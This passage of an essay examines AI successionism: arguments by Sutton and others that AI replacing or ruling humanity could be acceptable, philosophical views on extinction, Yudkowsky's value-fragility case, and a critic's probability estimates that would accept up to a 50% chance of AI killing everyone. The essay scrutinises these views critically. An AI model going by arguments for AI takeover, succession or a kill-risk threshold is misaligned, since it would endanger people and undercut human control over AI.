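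Much of the argument is about what mathematics is for. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. By that standard, people still have plenty to do. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that an attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof passed 250,000 pages, and that the mathematician who produced it with Anthropic's AI called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The Association for Human Mathematics complains in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof does not advance understanding the way a century of human work on the problem did.

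Aaronson also wants human understanding to stay central, but is impatient with the association, which had objected to the October release on the grounds that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson imagines G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Ramanujan, the self-taught genius who sent him pages of strange new formulas.

On Thurston's answer, mathematicians are needed as explainers only while AI explains its proofs badly. Once it explains them well, people could still enjoy understanding a proof, since no machine can do that for them, but they would be students rather than discoverers. Some mathematicians already seem to be choosing Suits's solution by voluntarily giving up the easiest way to reach a goal, though they would probably dislike the comparison with golf. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, refuses to use AI at all, and the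 association lets members pledge to do research without it.

These reactions mix the loss of meaning with mathematicians' worries about their jobs, their students and the power of AI companies. Many also date from the first few days. People who grow up with AI that proves theorems may miss the old role as little as today's accountants miss adding up columns by hand.

### Would expecting extinction drain life of meaning?

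The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks our sense of purpose depends, though we seldom notice it, on other people being alive after we die. He argues for this with two thought experiments in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013).

Suppose you will live a long and healthy life, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after your death. Scheffler thinks most people would still be horrified and would lose interest in much of what they do. Working on a cancer treatment that is decades away would seem pointless, and writing a novel or passing on a tradition might too.

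That may be only because the asteroid would kill people you love, so Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for 25 years. Nobody in this world has to die early, but he expects that people would still become apathetic and depressed. Yet we carry on quite happily knowing that everyone now alive will die. Scheffler concludes that in some ways, the survival of strangers who don't yet exist matters more to us than our own.

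If he is right, extinction could do harm before it killed anyone, and so could a mistaken belief that it was coming. The effect should grow with the estimated chance of extinction. If there were a 2% chance of extinction within 30 years, a 30-year cancer project would keep 98% of its expected benefit to later patients. At 70%, it would keep only 30%, and someone who believed that figure might reasonably do something else.

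If machines cured cancer first, that would also end the researcher's project, but her patients would live. If she cared more about them than about saving them herself, she would have reason to celebrate.

Replying to Scheffler in the same book, Harry Frankfurt objects that we value many things for their own sake. Music, friendship and a good meal don't need future generations to make them worthwhile. This limits Scheffler's claim without refuting it, because he says only that much of what we do would lose its point. The objection also suggests that long projects would lose the most meaning, while everyday pleasures might survive.

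Wolf, who also replies in the book, brings up the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. We laugh at him, although humanity will almost certainly end at some point. Wolf asks why a near end should spoil our projects if a distant one shouldn't. A near end would undermine cancer research, since a cure found just before it would reach hardly any patients. It is much less clear why it should spoil work on a novel, which readers might enjoy for 20 years instead of 200. Wolf also hopes that people facing the end would find purpose in comforting and caring for each other.

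In a 2014 review, Mark Johnston objected that Scheffler risks making life into a Ponzi scheme. If each generation's lives get their value from the next, the last generation's lives are worthless, and so are those of everyone before them. That would be a serious problem if all value worked this way, but the last generation could still have friendship, music and kindness.

Nobody has tested Scheffler's prediction about how people would react. Many people with a terminal illness still find their lives meaningful, but they expect their families and everyone else to outlive them, so their experience doesn't test his prediction.

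## Would it matter less if AI successors carried on after us?

In Scheffler's infertile world, the last people leave nobody behind. If AI replaced humanity instead, someone might still finish our science, make new art and perhaps remember us. A few influential people think this would make the end of humanity acceptable, or even welcome.

Moravec, who thought of machines as our children, gave another reason to stay calm. He argued that competition would push human and machine minds towards the same efficient design, so beings we would recognise as human wouldn't last long whether or not machines replaced us. The critic who split p(doom) into seven layers doubts this, because people who were still in charge could choose a different future.

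The best-known advocate of AI succession today is Richard Sutton, an AI researcher who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described designed minds as the latest great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He said that parents make intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works, but designers who understood it could improve it on purpose. Sutton thinks we can choose whether to see AI as our offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified.

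In a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, the writer David A. Price called people with such views "cheerful apocalyptics". They include Google's co-founder Larry Page, who argued that it would be wrong to restrain digital minds. According to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, the technologist Jaron Lanier thinks that few people hold such views, but that those who do are in positions of great influence.

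Not everyone who expects humanity to end wants AI to replace it. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people in Silicon Valley want to become the successors themselves, by merging with machines or copying their minds into computers. Public statements can be hard to classify. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", as Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do. Many readers took this as an endorsement of replacing humanity, but Musk didn't say in the post what should happen to people afterwards.

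Handing control to AI is a different proposal from succession, because people could live on under AI rule. An essay from Forethought supports it, arguing that AI will probably be wiser and more virtuous than people. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an AI developer who doesn't want this outcome but expects it, and prefers it to everyone dying. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recently rejected the idea, but *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) doubts the denial. Permanent rule by a kind AI would disempower people, but defenders of succession have to justify something much worse if it involves killing them.

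### Will it happen, and should it?

Sutton gives a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level AI but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

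The first step in Sutton's argument is weaker than it looks, because countries can cooperate without a world government, as they did when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The fourth step is also doubtful, since an AI aligned with its owners might gain power for them rather than for itself. Sutton's conclusion also covers humans enhanced by AI, and none of the steps shows that everyone else must die. Chimpanzees have survived alongside a more intelligent species, although humans have left them worse off.

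Even if succession were certain, we would still have to ask whether it was good. Every patient will eventually die, but that doesn't excuse a doctor who kills one. Sutton accepts that succession could go well or badly, and is open to change partly because humanity's record is poor. Patel replies that someone who disliked the tsar in the early 1900s still had good reason to ask what would replace him.

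Sutton also asks whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. This is a good argument against treating a conscious AI as mere property. But if a child were likely to kill the neighbours, the parents would want some way to stop it. Sutton told Patel that any change should be voluntary. That condition would rule out an AI takeover, and also replacement unless people agreed to it.

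Sutton thinks it would be all right for humans to go if they were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. But judging what is best requires a standard, and the universe doesn't provide one. Landymore makes a similar objection, asking why anyone should think humanity has a cosmic duty to produce its own replacement.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by Jan Kulveit, suggests that successionism appeals to people who build AI while believing it could be catastrophic, because it lets them feel they are on the right side of history. That may be true, but having a motive to believe something doesn't make it wrong, and opponents of successionism have a motive too, because they want to live.

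### Would the killing still be wrong?

The philosopher Émile Torres separates "going extinct", the process by which people die out, from "being extinct", the situation afterwards. Nearly everyone agrees that a violent process would be terrible, but philosophers disagree about whether being extinct would be bad.

According to what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. On these views, if everyone freely decided not to have children and humanity faded away, the extinction itself would not be bad. Torres leans towards these views but still thinks an AI catastrophe would be almost unimaginably terrible.

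Further-loss views also count the value of everything that would otherwise have happened as a loss. Derek Parfit compared peace, a disaster that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference in badness was much greater between the two disasters than between peace and the first disaster, because only the second ends the human future. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years at a steady population.

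Pro-extinctionists think a world without people would be better, usually because it would contain less suffering. Almost all of them oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

The table applies these views to cases with and without successors whose lives are good.

| View | AI kills everyone and nothing follows | AI kills everyone and successors flourish | People freely stop having children and successors flourish |
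|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | As bad as eight billion early deaths | Just as bad | Not bad |
| Further loss | Much worse than the deaths alone | The deaths are terrible, but some of the lost future is made good | Perhaps little or no loss |
| Pro-extinction | The deaths are terrible, but the empty world is an improvement | The deaths are terrible, and successors who can suffer may be no improvement | Good that human suffering ends, but successors may suffer |

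Successors can therefore make up for some of the lost future, but they can't give the dead their lives back. Killing a family would still be murder if the killer gave their house to a larger, happier one. Few people would accept the new family's happiness as a justification, though a strict utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, might argue on the same grounds that trillions of happy successors would outweigh eight billion murders.

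People who agree that human extinction would be bad can also mean different things by "human". Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include any descendants with moral status at least comparable to ours, even if they aren't biological. By these definitions, an AI could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction.

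### Does humanity have value of its own?

Scheffler argues that part of valuing something is wanting it to last. If so, someone who values human singing, jokes and family celebrations has reason to want them to continue, even if something equally good replaced them. AI successors could finish a theory of physics for us but not carry on a family's Sunday lunches.

According to *Can Humanity Survive AI*, Page has reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist". The word would fit someone willing to torture a conscious machine because it wasn't human. But people can want their own kind to survive without thinking that others are worthless, just as parents can put their own child first without wishing harm on other children.

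Successors would also have no obvious need to get rid of us. The Earth gets so little of the Sun's energy that a future with both humans and successors could be almost as large as one with successors alone. Torres thinks sharing the world is implausible because the successors would see ordinary people as useless and in the way. Torres may be right about how they would behave, but this is a poor defence of replacement, because beings that would kill eight billion people for so little gain would be hard to describe as our moral superiors.

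### Could the successors be worthless?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a future in which competition favours AI systems made of specialised parts that trade services with one another. One part might calculate and another negotiate, but none would be conscious. Bostrom compares their society to a Disneyland without children, because it could be far richer and more inventive than ours with no one there to enjoy it.

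Some supporters of succession accept that this would be a disaster. In Faggella's *Martin Rees*, an interview with the British cosmologist, the case for stepping aside depends on the machines being conscious. That condition is sensible, but nobody knows how to check whether a machine meets it. Language models are more likely to describe themselves as conscious when researchers suppress features linked to lying. But the models learned from the writing of people who sincerely describe themselves as conscious, so they might produce the same words without feeling anything.

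Yudkowsky thinks consciousness is only one of several things that could go missing. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that a future not shaped by detailed human values "will contain almost nothing of worth". He gives examples in which an AI has nearly all of our values but lacks one:

- Without boredom, it might replay a single wonderful experience for ever.
- Without concern for reality, it might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither.
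- Without any value placed on experience, it might make real discoveries that nobody enjoyed.

A common reply is that any intelligent being would get bored. Yudkowsky answers that an efficient mind needs to explore only until it finds something good enough. By that logic, someone choosing dinner every night would try new dishes for a while, settle on the best and never order anything else. The critic of p(doom) points out that language models tend to get stuck repeating themselves, so developers have to build in something like boredom. Such a mechanism would stop useless repetition, but it might not make an AI tire of a perfect experience.

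Yudkowsky would welcome successors very different from us, such as a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures we couldn't understand. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he picks out sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important qualities, and says we might want to be friends with aliens that had evolved just these. He argues that the wish for a varied and wonderful universe is itself a human value. An AI whose only goal was paperclips wouldn't share that value, and no law of nature would make it do so.

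This is a strong reply to the assumption that greater intelligence brings a better future, but the claim that losing one value could ruin everything is less convincing. A universe of endlessly repeated happiness seems better than an empty one, even if it sounds dull. Yudkowsky's examples also remove a value completely, whereas a real AI might have a weaker or slightly different version of it. People already vary in how much novelty they want, and someone who has spent 40 summers on the same beach may have had a very good life. The argument is most persuasive about consciousness, because without it nobody could benefit from the future.

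### What are the chances of worthwhile successors?

The critic of p(doom) tries to quantify this using Yudkowsky's standard that a good future contains conscious beings who care about each other and have fun. The critic divides that standard into six features.

| Feature | Estimate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| They are conscious | 80% | Language models already seem to have some awareness of themselves |
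| There is more than one of them | 90% | Distance in space would divide even a single AI into separate minds |
| They care about each other | 99%, if they want to have fun | Games are better with willing partners |
| They get bored | 90% | AI needs a way to escape loops |
| They don't cheat their own reward system | 80% | An AI that did would be too unreliable to use |
| They keep learning | 90% | Successful AI agents already look for new things to learn |

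An AI that cheated its own reward system would trigger the signal for success without achieving anything, as heroin gives people pleasure they haven't earned. The critic considers a seventh feature, a sense of free will, unnecessary and leaves it out. Including it at the critic's estimate of 50% would halve the result.

Multiplying the six gives

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.46,

or about 46%. The critic lowers this to one in three, since the list is incomplete.

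Apart from the link between caring and fun, the multiplication assumes that the features are independent, meaning that having one makes the others no more or less likely. But they probably share causes. The critic thinks an AI that relied mostly on searching through possible plans would be less likely to be conscious than one built mainly from a language model, and the same design choice could easily affect boredom and learning. Depending on how often the features occur together, the individual estimates allow the chance of all six to be anywhere from about 30% to about 79%, so two people could accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether worthwhile successors were likely.

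The critic next estimates the chance of a completely worthless future by multiplying the chances that each feature is missing:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0000004,

or one in 2.5 million. This calculation has more serious problems. If there were only one mind, it would have no others to care about, so the 0.01 should be 1. That change alone raises the answer to one in 25,000. If the missing features also tended to go together, the answer could be as high as 10%.

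The calculation also assumes that a future is worthless only if all six features are missing. Yudkowsky argues that losing one could be enough. The chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.46, or 54%, which is more than a million times the critic's figure. The chance of a worthless future is probably somewhere between the two, because some losses matter more than others. But if a future without consciousness has no value, the critic's own 80% estimate for consciousness implies at least a 20% chance of a worthless future.

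Even AI successors with all six features wouldn't guarantee a good future. A group of conscious, curious AIs could care about each other and still want to turn everything into paperclips. They could also be miserable, in which case a future full of them might be worse than an empty one.

### A choice between two dangers

The critic uses the idea of worthwhile successors to argue against a 30-year pause in AI development. The argument imagines two buttons:

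- The first pauses AI but brings a 15% chance of a nuclear war that kills 95% of people. The survivors never rebuild an industrial society, because the easily reached fossil fuels have gone. Their descendants live on Earth until they eventually die out.
- The second continues AI development but brings a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. The killers are a successor species that settles the universe and creates a future 70% as valuable as the one humans would have made.

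The critic would press the second button, mainly because of the number of future lives, but agrees that creating murderous successors on purpose would be an atrocity. The critic generously assumes that the war's survivors would maintain a population of 580 million for a million years, giving 5.8 × 10¹⁴ years of life. Bostrom's low estimate for a civilisation that spreads through space is 10³⁴ years of life, more than ten billion billion times as much.

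This reasoning would allow AI risk up to a limit we can calculate. Let *a* be the chance that AI kills everyone, and *v* the value of the successors' future as a share of ours. Continuing with AI loses *a* × (1 − *v*) of the future's expected value, and pausing loses almost exactly 15%. If *v* is 0.7, continuing is better as long as *a* is below 0.15 / 0.3, or 50%. The limit changes a great deal if we count different things.

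| What counts | Highest acceptable chance that AI kills everyone |
|---|---|
| Whether humanity survives the disaster | 0% |
| Deaths among people alive today | About 14% |
| All future lives, if successors are worthless | 15% |
| All future lives, if successors have a one-in-three chance of being worth 70% | About 20% |
| All future lives, if successors are certain to be worth 70% | 50% |

At the critic's 10%, the second button is better on every row except the first, even for someone who gives no weight to future lives. Its expected death toll is 800 million, compared with 1.14 billion for the first button, so the result comes mostly from assuming that AI is less dangerous than a pause. The critic says the first button would be better if the successors were worthless, but a 10% chance of losing everything would still be better than a 15% chance. The successors' value does affect how much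 danger from AI we would accept, and it could raise the limit from 15% to 50%.

That result is disturbing because it would permit an even chance of killing everyone for the sake of beings who don't yet exist. Someone who holds an equivalence view would reject it, since people who are never born don't miss out on anything. The critic also recognises that few of us are pure utilitarians, and warns against excusing a nearly worthless successor just because the universe is so big.

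The two buttons also leave out much of the real choice. Continuing with AI wouldn't remove the danger of nuclear war, and a race to build it might make war more likely. After a pause, AI development would presumably resume and still be dangerous, though researchers would have had 30 more years to make it safe. A collapse is also far from certain to be permanent. Killing 95% of people would leave about 400 million, close to the world's population in 1500, and the survivors would have libraries, scrap metal and rivers for hydroelectric power. Governments could choose a shorter pause, or allow narrow medical AI while banning superintelligence. They could also reduce the 15% by cutting their nuclear arsenals, which would weaken the case for accepting any given risk from AI.
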